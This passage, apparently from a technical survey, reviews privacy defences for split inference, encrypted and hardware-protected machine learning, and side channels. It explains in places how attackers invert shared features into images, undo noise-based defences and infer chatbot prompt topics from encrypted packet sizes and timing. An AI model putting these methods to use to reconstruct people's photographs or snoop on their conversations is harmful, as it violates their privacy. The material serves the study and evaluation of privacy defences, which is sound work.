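| 60 | 59.6% | 0.0887 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 60 lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points and increased the attacker's error by only 8%. One reason may be a loophole in the privacy term. If the device divides every feature by ten, the squared distances fall a hundredfold, but the server can undo this by multiplying by ten. InfoDecom also adds noise to the features, but this doesn't close the loophole, because its formula shrinks the noise in the same proportion as the features.

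A different part of InfoDecom had a much larger effect. Before the first layer, the device splits each picture into 64 frequencies, as JPEG compression does, and discards the strongest, which carry broad areas of brightness and colour. Keeping 41 frequencies instead of 54 raised the attacker's MSE by 78% and lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. However, MSE overstates the protection, because the remaining frequencies carry edges and fine texture, which can stay legible even if the brightness is wrong.

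### Removing channels and training against a simulated attacker

A channel is one of the grids that make up a convolutional network's features. *DISCO* (Singh, Chopra and colleagues, 2020) uses a small network on the device to select which channels to set to zero for each picture. Different channels often contain the same information, so the device first cuts the picture into 64 patches and feeds them in separately. Removing a channel should then remove information that the others do not contain.

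DISCO learns which channels to remove by training against a simulated attacker. The general form of this training is

$$\min_{f,\,s}\;\Big(L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \max_{g}\, G(g)\Big),$$

where $f$ stands for the device's layers, $s$ for the server's, and $G(g)$ for how well the simulated attacker $g$ rebuilds the picture or predicts the attribute. The attacker trains to raise $G$ while the defender trains to lower it. In DISCO, only the network that selects channels learns to resist the attacker, and the other layers learn only the task.

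In the main reconstruction test, DISCO lowered the SSIM from 0.88 to 0.38, and accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.7%. Ordinary training against a simulated attacker lowered the SSIM only to 0.68. The SSIM figures come from a white-box search, but Singh and colleagues found that a trained decoder (an inverse network) was a stronger attack on DISCO. They say the faces it reconstructed were realistic but no longer showed the original person.

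DISCO can also target one attribute. An attacker could predict race with 31.9% accuracy from an ordinary sex classifier's features and with 19.0% accuracy from DISCO's, while accuracy on sex fell from 82.4% to 81.5%. DISCO worked less well when the attribute was closely related to the task. For a smile detector, it lowered the attacker's accuracy in predicting whether the mouth was open by only 3.1 percentage points, from 81.4% to 78.3%.

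PATROL, a defence reviewed in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026), combines a simulated attacker with pruning. Pruning removes less useful parts of a network, so a device with limited computing power can run more layers. Later layers usually keep less of the information that the task doesn't need, but Chen and colleagues' attack on vision transformers showed that depth alone is not a reliable defence.

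### Dividing the features among servers

*From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes PrivDFS, a system that avoids running many layers on the device by sending different parts of the features to different servers. The device runs one convolutional layer, scrambles the features and divides them among three servers. Each server processes its own share, and the device combines the three results into an answer. The design assumes that the servers do not pool their data.

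A diffusion attack trained on similar but not identical pictures rebuilt images from one share with an SSIM of 0.43 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.95 for ordinary split inference. Lowering the SSIM to a similar level by adding layers would require about 70 times as much computation on the device. On CelebA, the SSIM fell from 0.84 to 0.13. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 92.5% on CIFAR-10 and by half a point on CelebA, although Liu and colleagues describe the method as having no accuracy loss.

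Dividing the features contributed little to this protection. When Liu and colleagues divided the channels at random, the SSIM on CIFAR-10 was still 0.89. Most of the protection came from a scrambling step that cuts the features into patches and shifts them between channels. Without it, the SSIM rose to 0.91 and accuracy recovered to 96.4%, so the step also accounts for most of the accuracy loss.

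One version of PrivDFS gives users different secret keys that determine how the features are scrambled. An attack trained with one key failed on features scrambled with another, reaching an SSIM of only 0.19, compared with 0.77 when the keys matched. Accuracy fell as the number of keys grew, from 91.1% with two keys to 85.0% with 16. If a company assigned one of 16 keys to each device at random, an attacker who bought a few dozen devices would probably have most of the keys.

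The table summarises how the designers tested each system.

| Defence | Data | Layers before the split | Accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shredder | Five image datasets, one text dataset | Up to the last convolution | Lost 1.58% on average | No reconstruction |
| NoPeek | CIFAR-10, faces, retina scans | Up to the second stage of ResNet-18 | 82% on faces with the defence | Inverse network |
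| InfoScissors | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | First convolution | Lost under 2 points | Inverse network, white-box search |
| InfoDecom | CIFAR-10, CelebA | First convolution | 73.3% on CIFAR-10 with the defence | Inverse network |
| DISCO | CIFAR-10, two face datasets | Usually four blocks of ResNet-18 | Lost 1.7 points | White-box search, inverse network |
| PrivDFS | CIFAR-10, CelebA | First convolution | Lost 4.3 and 0.5 points | Diffusion |

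### Undoing the protection

*Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) tested whether an attacker could repair protected features before inverting them. The attacker must be able to submit pictures and have a dataset similar to the classifier's training data.

1. The attacker trains their own copy of the classifier, with no defence.
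2. They run the same pictures through the protected device layers and through their own copy. This gives a protected and a clean set of features for each picture.
3. They train a network to turn the protected features into clean ones.
4. Alongside it, they train an inverse network to turn the cleaned features into pictures.

Yang and colleagues tried this on three defences: training against a simulated attacker, adding Laplace noise, and dropout, in which the device sets 90% of the features to zero at random. The table shows the results for an early split of ResNet-50 on CelebA. The SSIM without any defence was 0.785.

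| Defence | MSE, ordinary attack | MSE, repaired features | SSIM, ordinary attack | SSIM, repaired features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacker | 0.124 | 0.032 | 0.370 | 0.618 |
| Laplace noise | 0.172 | 0.090 | 0.289 | 0.500 |
| Dropout | 0.088 | 0.052 | 0.416 | 0.591 |

The paper's headline figure, a 74.2% improvement on the ordinary attack, measured by the fall in MSE, comes from the first row. It is the best single result, not an average. When the device ran all the convolutional layers and the pooling layer after them, the improvement against the same defence was only 1.6%.

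Yang and colleagues trained the ordinary attack's inverse network on protected features too, but the attack failed to use information that those features still contained.

They also varied the weight on the privacy term in training against a simulated attacker, using an early split of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

| Weight | Accuracy | SSIM, ordinary attack | SSIM, repaired features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.1% | 0.945 | 0.950 |
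| 2 | 79.8% | 0.457 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 76.5% | 0.309 | 0.490 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. The change halved the SSIM under the ordinary attack but reduced it by less than a third under the stronger one, so a designer who tested only the ordinary attack would overestimate the protection gained.

Yang and colleagues did not test Shredder, NoPeek or DISCO, so the 74.2% does not apply to those defences. Liu and colleagues used their diffusion attack on Shredder and obtained an SSIM of 0.78 on CIFAR-10 and 0.62 on CelebA. Shredder was a competitor to their own system, and they may not have tuned it as carefully as its designers would. Perera and colleagues' attack of November 2026 recovered objects' outlines almost as well with DISCO as without it.

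### What sparse features reveal

Sparsifying means sending only the largest features and treating the rest as zero, which saves bandwidth. Some researchers have argued that it also protects privacy because the server receives fewer numbers, but the device must also send the positions of those numbers. In August 2026, Hoefler and colleagues measured how much the positions and the values each reveal.

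They split ResNet-18 after its second stage, kept the largest 5% of the features, and sent either the positions without the values or the values at random positions. Each time, they trained an inverse network on exactly what the device sent, and also tried a white-box search. The first three columns of results are for small photographs of objects. The last column is from a separate test on faces, and shows how often face-recognition software's first guess matched a reconstruction to the right person out of 211.

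| What the device sends | Accuracy | SSIM, inverse network | SSIM, search | Right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 53.1% | 0.559 | 0.436 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, with positions | 52.2% | 0.435 | 0.213 | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 49.8% | 0.428 | 0.059 | 24.5% |
| Values at random positions | 16.2% | 0.145 | 0.038 | 1.1% |

The positions alone revealed almost as much as the complete sparse features. They take up at most about 2,350 bits per object photograph, compared with about 98,000 for the uncompressed picture. When Hoefler and colleagues tested the inverse network on people who were not in its training data, the first guess at a person's identity was still right 20.8% of the time, about 44 times the rate expected by chance.

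Position matters because each feature responds to a particular pattern in a particular part of the picture. A list of the strongest features therefore roughly describes which patterns appear where. Encrypting the values or adding noise to them would leave this description intact.

Hoefler and colleagues also tried sending the same positions for every picture, so that the positions revealed nothing. The values still leaked information. Choosing new random positions for each picture stopped nearly all of the leakage, but the server could no longer classify the pictures.

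### Why a failed attack proves little

A failed reconstruction sets no upper limit on what the features leak. In the sparsity study, the white-box search scored only 0.059 on the positions, which would suggest excellent privacy to anyone who had not also trained an inverse network. On faces, it scored higher after Hoefler and colleagues shuffled the positions in blocks, although shuffling destroys information. The search was badly suited to yes-or-no positions.

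A designer therefore needs to test against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs or trains the attack accordingly. An inverse network trained on ordinary features may fail on protected ones only because they differ from its training data. But training on protected features is not enough by itself, as Yang and colleagues' ordinary attack shows. The attacker also needs enough data, a suitable network and as much tuning as the designer gave the defence. Duan and colleagues tested InfoScissors against an attack they call adaptive, but that attack tried to recover the predictions, not the pictures.

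The simulated attacker used in training is a particularly poor test of the finished defence, because the defence was trained to beat that attacker. Singh and colleagues warn that relying on it "may give a false sense of privacy". A new attacker trained after the defence is final provides a fairer test.

### Attackers with less data or access

Defenders can reply that these tests assume too strong an attacker. Liu and colleagues argue that a service can limit each customer's queries and detect automated collection, so a real attacker may have only a small dataset. An intruder who briefly copies features from a server may be unable to run any pictures through the device's layers.

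The sparsity study partly supports this. The inverse network's SSIM on positions was 0.173 with 100 training pictures and 0.414 with 100,000. Hoefler and colleagues point out that 0.173 beats the white-box search, but an attacker who ignored the features and always guessed the average picture would have scored about 0.145. Lack of data can therefore protect users, but it also makes the InfoScissors test, in which the attacker had only 40 pictures, hard to interpret.

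The reply is much less convincing when the attacker is the company that runs the service, because it isn't bound by its own query limits and often has the training data. Attackers don't need all of these advantages. Yang and colleagues' attack worked about equally well when the attacker's copy of the classifier had a different architecture, and the inverse network in the sparsity study worked on classes of object that weren't in its training pictures. Ready-made image generators, like the one in Ren and colleagues' attack, reduce the need for data further.

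### Hiding one attribute

Defenders may also choose a narrower goal, such as hiding a person's sex rather than the whole picture. This seems easier because the defence has to remove only one fact, and the designer can measure success directly. In *PriPHiT*, Sepehri, Pad and colleagues (2024) trained a smile detector this way. An attacker predicting sex from its features did only 0.4 percentage points better than guessing without them, and accuracy on smiles fell by 2.14%.

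Sepehri and colleagues consider hiding an attribute a stricter requirement than preventing reconstruction, because an attacker who cannot rebuild the picture may still be able to tell the person's sex. But each goal is harder in one respect. Hiding sex rules out a perfect copy of the face, which would normally reveal it, but the features could still reveal the background, the clothes and much of the face. Preventing a recognisable reconstruction means removing far more information, but it can still leave the one bit the user most wants to hide.

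Shredder's tests show the same trade-off. Given labels for identity, the attribute to hide, it made an identity classifier fail more often but removed less information overall than the version without labels. Hiding one attribute therefore suits a service that knows which fact its users want to protect, although an attacker may still recover it. Song and Shmatikov had already used a method like Yang and colleagues' repair step to recover attributes that a defence had removed.

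### Leaks that remain

With Shredder, NoPeek, InfoDecom and DISCO, the server still computes the answer, so its operator sees it and the output scores. A dishonest supplier could use those scores to encode another attribute. InfoScissors and PrivDFS keep the final step on the device. InfoScissors also trains the server's features to reveal less about the answer. On CIFAR-10, this made an attacker's guesses no more accurate than chance and lowered the model's accuracy by less than half a point.

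None of these defences protects the original picture on an infected phone, or metadata that an app sends separately. They also do not hide when the device sends a message or what it emits while computing. Sparsifying could add a side channel, because the compressed list of positions may be longer for some pictures than for others.

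## Tests of encryption and protected hardware

With noise and retraining, the server's operator can still read the features and try to invert them. Encryption and protected hardware are meant to keep the features unreadable while a remote machine computes with them. These methods require more time and network traffic, and the faster designs usually require the user to trust another party.

### Splitting each number into random shares

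Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's inputs. Many protocols begin by splitting each number into random shares. Suppose a user wants two servers to double the number 7 without learning it. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11.

1. The user picks a random share, 3, for the first server. The second server's share must then be 4, because 3 + 4 = 7.
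2. Each server doubles its share, which gives 6 and 8.
3. The user adds the results and gets 14, which equals 3 modulo 11.

Real systems use a much larger modulus, so an answer of 14 stays 14. Neither server learns anything from its own share, because a share of 3 is equally likely whatever the secret number is.

A linear layer only multiplies features by fixed weights and adds up the results, so the servers can compute it in the same way, without exchanging messages. Non-linear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are harder. For example, if the numbers 6 to 10 stand for −5 to −1, then 7 means −4 and ReLU should turn it into 0. But if 7 is split into the shares 3 and 4, both shares are positive, so applying ReLU to each one changes nothing and the sum still means −4. For every ReLU in the network, the servers have to exchange messages to work out the sign without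 revealing the number.

Researchers have spent years reducing this overhead. Gazelle, a 2018 system described in *PRICE* (Nguyen, Manh and colleagues, 2026), ran 20 to 30 times faster than earlier systems by combining homomorphic encryption with garbled circuits, another cryptographic technique. Delphi, a cryptographic inference service that *ROSETTA* (2026) lists among earlier systems, dates from the same period. By 2023, PUMA's designers were advertising secure inference on the language model LLaMA-7B in five minutes (cited in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, 2026). According to *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), the main overheads in deploying such systems are still the large volume of data sent and the many rounds of messages.

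No party sees the features as long as the parties keep their shares separate. Whoever receives all the shares of the answer, normally the user, can read it. The user's device is one of the parties in some protocols, while others rely on two or three servers not to collude. Asi, Boemer and colleagues (2024), in *Wally*, object that users immediately lose all privacy if two such servers collude, and that two independent organisations willing to run a demanding computation together are hard to find.

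### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server and one exchange of messages. The user encrypts the input and sends it, the server computes on the encrypted data, and the user decrypts the result with a key the server never has.

A scheme called CKKS packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted message, each in its own slot. The server can add two messages slot by slot, multiply them slot by slot, or rotate the slots, which moves every number along by the same number of places. To evaluate a linear layer, it has to build a matrix multiplication out of these operations. Suppose the encrypted features are (5, 6) and the layer's weights are

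$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

1. The server takes the main diagonal of the weights, (1, 4), and multiplies it by the features slot by slot. The result is (5, 24).
2. It rotates the features by one place to get (6, 5), and multiplies them by the other diagonal, (2, 3). The result is (12, 15).
3. It adds the two results and gets (17, 39), which is the correct output of the layer.

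The server has the weights but can never read the features or the output. Rotations take much of the time. For a final layer with 768 features and 1,000 classes, the standard version of this method needs 1,023 rotations. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the number to 32 by packing several rows of weights together.

ReLU can't be computed with additions and multiplications alone, so designers usually replace it with a polynomial that closely approximates it. Evaluating a polynomial requires repeatedly multiplying encrypted numbers by each other. Even $x^8$ takes three multiplications in a row, for $x^2$, $x^4$ and $x^8$. The server can do only a limited number of successive multiplications before it has to run bootstrapping, a slow step that makes further ones possible. A linear layer uses up just one. Transformers also contain softmax and layer normalisation, which need more elaborate approximations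 because they involve exponentials, division and square roots.

The table shows how long encrypted inference takes. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only a rough guide to progress.

| System | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoNets (2016) | Small network, MNIST digits | About 250 seconds for a batch of about 4,100 |
| Multiplexed convolutions (2022) | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2,271 seconds for one picture on one processor thread |
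| NeuJeans (2024) | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 14 seconds |
| NeuJeans (2024) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 56 seconds |
| Channel-by-channel packing (2025) | Deep network, CIFAR-10 | 16 seconds per picture in a batch of 512 |
| MOAI (2026) | Transformer | 2.4 minutes per input, averaged over a batch, on one GPU |

The average time per picture in a batch can understate how long a user waits. At 16 seconds per picture, a batch of 512 takes over two hours, and a user who submits one photograph has to wait for the whole batch. That system also needed about 370 gigabytes of memory.

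The most recent system, *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), cut running time by 52.8% compared with THOR, the best earlier system of its kind. Part of the gain came from new methods for computing softmax and layer normalisation without rotations, which removed 2,448 rotations in BERT-base, a small language model.

Encrypted text also takes up far more space. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a multi-GPU system, reports that encryption increases the data for 1,024 tokens from about 2 megabytes to 1.3 gigabytes. With 2,048 tokens, BERT-base needs over 700 gigabytes for its encoded weights alone. Researchers have applied homomorphic encryption to Llama 3 8B, but a chatbot must run the model again for each token of its answer, so this overhead would add up quickly.

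Homomorphic encryption hides both the features and the model's output scores from the server, but whoever holds the decryption key can read the scores and can still leak a hidden attribute by sharing them.

### PRICE and its trusted edge server

PRICE, an October 2026 design by Nguyen and colleagues, classifies a photograph in under 0.2 seconds. It does so by encrypting only the last layer's computation and adding a third computer, called the edge server, between the phone and the cloud.

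1. The phone sends the photograph to the edge server, which might belong to a hospital, an employer or a mobile network.
2. The edge server decrypts the connection and runs every layer except the last on the unencrypted photograph. This gives 512 or 768 features.
3. It encrypts the features and sends them to the cloud.
4. The cloud applies the last layer to the encrypted features and returns encrypted scores.
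5. The edge server decrypts the scores, picks the highest and sends the answer to the phone.

With ten classes or fewer, this took about 57 milliseconds. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it took 185 milliseconds: 92 on the edge server, 19 on the network and 74 in the cloud. These times leave out the phone's connection to the edge server, and the link to the cloud was a very fast cable. The encrypted features and the encrypted scores were each about 263 kilobytes. Encryption did not change accuracy on any of the five datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 85.99%.

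The cloud receives only encrypted data, but the edge server has access to the photograph, the features, the scores and the answer, and it holds the decryption key. An intruder on the edge server would gain everything that an intruder in an ordinary cloud service would. The user must therefore trust whoever runs the edge server instead of the cloud company. A patient may be comfortable with that if the hospital runs the server, since the hospital already has the scan, but an employee may be less comfortable if the employer runs it.

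It is also unclear what the cloud contributes. The last layer of the ImageNet classifier needs 768,000 multiplications, which the edge server could probably do in under a millisecond. Sending them to the cloud under encryption takes about 93 milliseconds. Using the cloud makes sense if its owner wants to keep the last layer's weights secret. Nguyen and colleagues mention an earlier design for that case, in which the user's own device runs the first layers and encrypts the features, so no edge server sees the photograph. They prefer a shared edge server because this avoids distributing keys and copies of the model to every phone. If users cannot trust the edge server, Nguyen and colleagues suggest moving its work into protected hardware, which they have not yet tested.

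### Apple's landmark search

Apple uses homomorphic encryption in Enhanced Visual Search, which arrived with iOS 18. The feature lets users find photographs of a landmark by typing its name, even if the photographs have no saved location.

A model on the phone looks for a part of the photograph that may contain a landmark and turns it into an embedding, a list of features that summarises it. The phone has to compare this embedding with those of known landmarks, but there are too many to store on the phone. *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale* (Rishi and Mughees, 2025) gives the size of a five-million-entry index as 1.2 gigabytes, while landmark search should take up only a few megabytes on the phone.

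If the phone sent the embedding unencrypted, Apple's server would learn where the user had been without reconstructing the photograph, because the comparison used to identify a landmark such as the Eiffel Tower would also reveal the landmark to Apple. The phone therefore encrypts the embedding, and the server computes its similarity to each landmark without decrypting it.

Encryption alone was too slow for Apple, which needed to handle tens of thousands of queries per second with less than one megabyte of traffic per query. To hide which entry the user wants, the server has to process every entry for each query. Tiptoe, an earlier system that does this, handled 909 queries per second on 10,000 processor cores with an index of 3.2 million entries, and each query took about 17 megabytes of traffic.

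Apple's solution is to divide the landmarks into clusters of similar ones and search only the relevant cluster. The phone stores a short description of each cluster, picks the closest and sends its number with the encrypted embedding. The server has to be able to read this number, which is a leak in itself, since a cluster might consist mostly of, say, alpine castles. Apple hides whose number it is in three ways:

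- The phone also sends fake queries for random clusters, on average one or two for each real one.
- It sends all its queries at random times within a fixed period.
- The queries pass through a relay run by another company, which removes the phone's network address.

The server then sees only the total number of queries, real and fake, that a large crowd sent to each cluster. The phone discards the answers to its fake queries, so this noise does not reduce search accuracy, unlike noise added to the features.

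Apple states the resulting guarantee as differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$ for each user's photo library. The photographs in one library can change the probability of any pattern of queries by a factor of at most $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. Rishi and Mughees give the same $\varepsilon$ but a much stricter $\delta$ of $10^{-9}$. Asi and colleagues, whose paper describes the method in detail, tested it with a stricter $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. The method needs many users, because with fewer, each phone would have to send more fake queries. On the same index as Tiptoe, it handled over 25,000 queries per second with 0.56 megabytes of traffic per query.

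Only the phone has the unencrypted embedding and the answer. The server returns encrypted similarity scores and the names of candidate landmarks. The phone then decrypts the scores and chooses among the candidates. Apple sees the cluster numbers but cannot tell who sent them unless the relay colludes with it. In that case, Apple could group the queries by phone, and between a third and a half of each phone's queries would be real. The embeddings would still be encrypted, but a series of cluster numbers might reveal roughly where someone had travelled.

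Apple also promises in *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos* not to store the requests after answering them. Users cannot check this, but that matters less than it would for an ordinary service because the decryption keys never leave the phone. Users can turn the feature off.

### How protected hardware and attestation work

Protected hardware lets the server compute on unencrypted data at nearly normal speed, in a part of the machine that the server's operator cannot read. The processor sets aside a region of memory, encrypts it and blocks access by all other software, including the operating system. Intel's SGX protects a single program's region, called an enclave, while its newer TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

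Before sending anything, the user needs evidence that the region exists and runs the right program. Attestation provides it.

1. The operator's software asks the processor to create an enclave and loads the program into it.
2. The processor computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The hardware signs the hash. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the program they expect.
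4. If both are right, the user opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave and sends a secret key through it.
5. The user encrypts each input with that key, and only the program in the enclave can decrypt it.

If the whole model runs inside the protected hardware, the operator sees neither the features nor the answer. But the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the attestation hash is useful only if somebody has inspected the program it identifies, because a program that writes every photograph to an unprotected disk would also pass attestation. Side channels and physical attacks on the hardware are further risks.

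Speed is the main practical obstacle. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, ran 14 times slower under TDX than on an unprotected GPU. It ran 13 times slower on the same processor without TDX, so almost all of the slowdown came from not using the GPU. Nvidia has released a GPU with its own protected mode, but Batan Arachchige and colleagues object that public specifications are scarce and that the GPU's memory may not be encrypted. Designers have therefore looked for ways to use an ordinary GPU for part of the work.

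### YerbaBuena

YerbaBuena, a 2018 system by Gu and colleagues, is designed for a company that has trained a classifier and rents a cloud server to run it. The system splits the classifier between an SGX enclave and the rest of the server because SGX processors of the time had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, too little for a large network.

1. The customer encrypts the first layers and the list of label names, and uploads them together with the remaining layers, which stay unencrypted.
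2. After attestation, the customer sends the enclave the key, and the enclave decrypts the first layers and the names.
3. A user submits an encrypted photograph. The enclave decrypts it, runs the first layers and passes the features out.
4. The unprotected part of the server runs the remaining layers and obtains the output scores.
5. It passes the highest scores back to the enclave, which looks up the names of those classes, encrypts them and returns them to the user.

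The cloud operator therefore sees the features at the split, all later features and the full list of scores, but not the photograph or the names. The user sees the named answer.

The customer chooses the split with the test that Gu and colleagues applied to the dashboard photograph. For layer $i$, it computes

$$\delta_i = \frac{\min_j D\big(F(x)\,\|\,F(z_{ij})\big)}{D\big(F(x)\,\|\,u\big)}.$$

Here $F(x)$ is the second classifier's list of probabilities for the photograph, and $F(z_{ij})$ is its list for the image made from grid $j$ of layer $i$. The list $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list is from another. The split can come at layer $i$ if $\delta$ is above 1 there and at every later layer, which rules out layer 4 of DenseNet.

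| Network | Layers inside the enclave | Share of the computation inside |
|---|---|---|
| Darknet Reference | 4 of 17 | 20.9% |
| Extraction | 3 of 28 | 10.9% |
| DenseNet | 21 of 306 | 30.3% |

With ordinary compiler settings, running one layer of the Extraction network in the enclave added 12% to the running time, and running ten added 28%. Most of the added time went to starting the enclave, which a permanent service would do only once. With faster arithmetic settings, which seemed to have no effect inside the enclave, the slowdown was between 1.64 and 2.54 times. The prototype also skipped attestation because of Intel's licensing procedure, so its users would have had no proof that the enclave was real.

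### Whether secret first layers prevent inversion

The features that leave YerbaBuena's enclave have no protection of their own. Gu and colleagues argue that the operator cannot invert them without the network's first layers. Searching for an image that produces the same features requires the parameters of those layers, which stay encrypted outside the enclave. Training an inverse network requires pairs of images and features, and the enclave rejects any image that does not carry a valid user's key. The argument is sound for these two attacks, but Gu and colleagues did not test it by running either one.

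The substitute-layer attack by He and colleagues could get around both obstacles, because YerbaBuena leaves the server's layers unencrypted. But on CIFAR-10 the attack worked only for a single layer. YerbaBuena's splits are deeper, and hiding the label names makes the attack harder still, so this result is mildly reassuring.

The assumption that the first layers are secret looks weaker. It holds only if the customer trained them and never published them. Many companies build on public models, and an operator could try the first layers of the popular ones. Even separately trained layers may be similar, since Song and Shmatikov found very similar early layers in networks trained for different tasks.

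The greatest weakness is that the operator can become a valid user if the customer offers the classifier to the public. The operator can then submit a few thousand photographs and record the features that leave the enclave for each one, which is enough to train an inverse network. Such attacks also work best when the split is early, as it is after three or four layers. Checking keys therefore protects a model that only the customer's own staff use, but not a public service whose cloud provider is the attacker.

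The same access would also reveal the hidden class names. The operator can submit a picture of a taxi and see which score rises to find the position that means "cab". The operator doesn't need this test if the classifier uses ImageNet's usual order of classes.

### Masking what leaves the hardware

A safer approach is to disguise the features before they leave. Slalom, a 2019 system by Tramèr and Boneh, does this for linear layers. The protected hardware adds a random mask $\eta$ to the features $x$, the GPU multiplies the sum by the weights $W$, and the hardware removes the mask's contribution:

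$$W(x + \eta) - W\eta = Wx.$$

If the weight is 2, the feature 7 and the mask 100, the GPU receives 107 and returns 214. The hardware subtracts 200, which it worked out in advance, and gets 14. Slalom uses whole numbers modulo a large prime and masks that are equally likely to have any value, so the masked features reveal as little to the GPU as one share of a secret reveals to a server. Because it uses whole numbers, Slalom has to round the features and weights, which changes the model's answers.

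SpliTEE, the system that Batan Arachchige and colleagues published in September 2026, masks features with Gaussian noise, so the model can keep its ordinary arithmetic. TDX protects the prompt, the non-linear functions and the choice of each output token, while an unprotected GPU does most of the multiplications. The GPU's operator sees only masked features, and the user receives the answer from the protected part. With another small model, Qwen3-4B, SpliTEE took up to 36 seconds to generate 800 tokens, compared with almost 83 seconds when the model ran entirely under TDX. On Llama-3.2-3B, SpliTEE was still about 8 times slower than an unprotected GPU.

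The hardware later subtracts this noise, so unlike the noise in Shredder, it does not have to be small enough for the model to tolerate. But computers store a limited number of digits, so more noise causes more rounding error. With seven digits, for example, 1.234567 plus 100,000 becomes 100,001.2, and subtracting 100,000 leaves 1.2. A lower value of the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ means more noise. At $\varepsilon = 1$, 84% of answers were identical to those of the unmodified model. With the much stricter setting $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{n}$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens, 10% were identical, although most kept their meaning. None of Slalom's answers were identical to those of the unmodified model.

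### What SpliTEE's privacy parameter means

SpliTEE's noise has standard deviation $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is an upper limit on how far the masked features move when one token changes. At $\varepsilon = 1$, this noise guarantees that an observer who sees one token's masked features once will be right at most 69% of the time when guessing which of two equally likely tokens produced them.

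The guarantee weakens as the observer sees more. For a whole prompt of $n$ tokens, the parameter becomes $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. With 100 tokens and $\varepsilon = 1$, it is 10, which would let an observer distinguish two completely different prompts almost every time. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{n}$ brings the limit for the whole prompt back to 69%.

Even this covers only one visit to the GPU. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, and features leave the protected hardware at three points in each, so the GPU receives 84 masked versions of every token's features while it processes the prompt. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the combined parameter for a single token is at least $\sqrt{84}$, or about 9, which gives almost no privacy guarantee. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that a precise figure should include every visit, but they leave out the repeated visits because covering them would take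 an overwhelming amount of noise. They rely on an attack experiment instead.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues trained a language model to reconstruct prompts from masked features in the first layer, giving it the weights and the noise settings. Without noise, 72% of the tokens it produced were in the original prompt, and the reconstruction's similarity in meaning was about 80%. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the figures were 13% and 5%. Two unrelated prompts shared 22% of their tokens on average, so the attack recovered nothing useful. The attack still failed at $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ and succeeded only at 2,500. They take this as a sign that $\varepsilon = 1$ is safe.

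The attack was weak, however. In the first layer, the features the GPU receives for each token depend only on that token. An attacker with the weights can compute these features for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary and choose the nearest match, much as Thomas and colleagues did. Without noise, this lookup should find every token, rather than the 72% that the attack found.

A rough calculation shows how noise would affect the lookup. Each token has 3,072 features. If the layer's learned scaling factors are all 1, the features of two unrelated tokens are about 78 apart, and the limit $\Delta$ is about 825. At $\varepsilon = 1000$, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.8, so the lookup would nearly always find the right token, although the trained attack failed completely. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the standard deviation is 825, and the attacker could tell two unrelated tokens apart only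 52% of the time. If the distances were similar in every layer, combining all 84 versions would raise this to about 67%. That is still far too low to pick one token out of 128,256, but an attacker could also use the grammar of the sentence and the token's effect on later positions. SpliTEE at $\varepsilon = 1$ may well be safe in practice, but nobody has tested it against an attack that combines evidence from all the layers.

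## Measurements on running systems: traffic, emissions and operator access

The attackers in the experiments so far worked from features, scores or masked numbers. A running service can also leak data through its traffic, its emissions and the people who operate it.

### Encrypted chatbot traffic

A chatbot usually sends its answer as it generates it, one or a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the words but normally not the length of each message. Suppose a service sends every token separately and encryption adds 50 bytes to each. Messages of 53, 57 and 52 bytes then contain tokens of 3, 7 and 2 characters. Thousands of phrases fit those three lengths, but far fewer sensible answers fit a sequence of 200 lengths. The time between messages can provide further clues.

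Inferring only the topic of a conversation is easier. The observer can hold their own conversations with the same chatbot, some about the topic and some not, and train a classifier on the recorded traffic. Whisper Leak, an attack introduced by McDonald and Bar Or (2025), infers a prompt's topic from packet sizes and timing, according to the review of earlier work in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026). The observer has to be on the network path between user and service, as an internet provider, an employer or the operator of a café's wireless network would be.

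Even an accurate classifier gives many false alarms when the topic is rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million concern the topic, and the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 real cases and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. An observer therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate to pick out strangers who discuss the topic, but can tolerate a much higher one when checking a particular person they already suspect.

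A service can pad every message to the same size, which hides the token lengths but uses more bandwidth. It can also send several tokens together, which makes the answer appear less smoothly. If it holds the answer back until it is complete, an observer can't see the timing between tokens, but can still see the total length unless the service pads that too.

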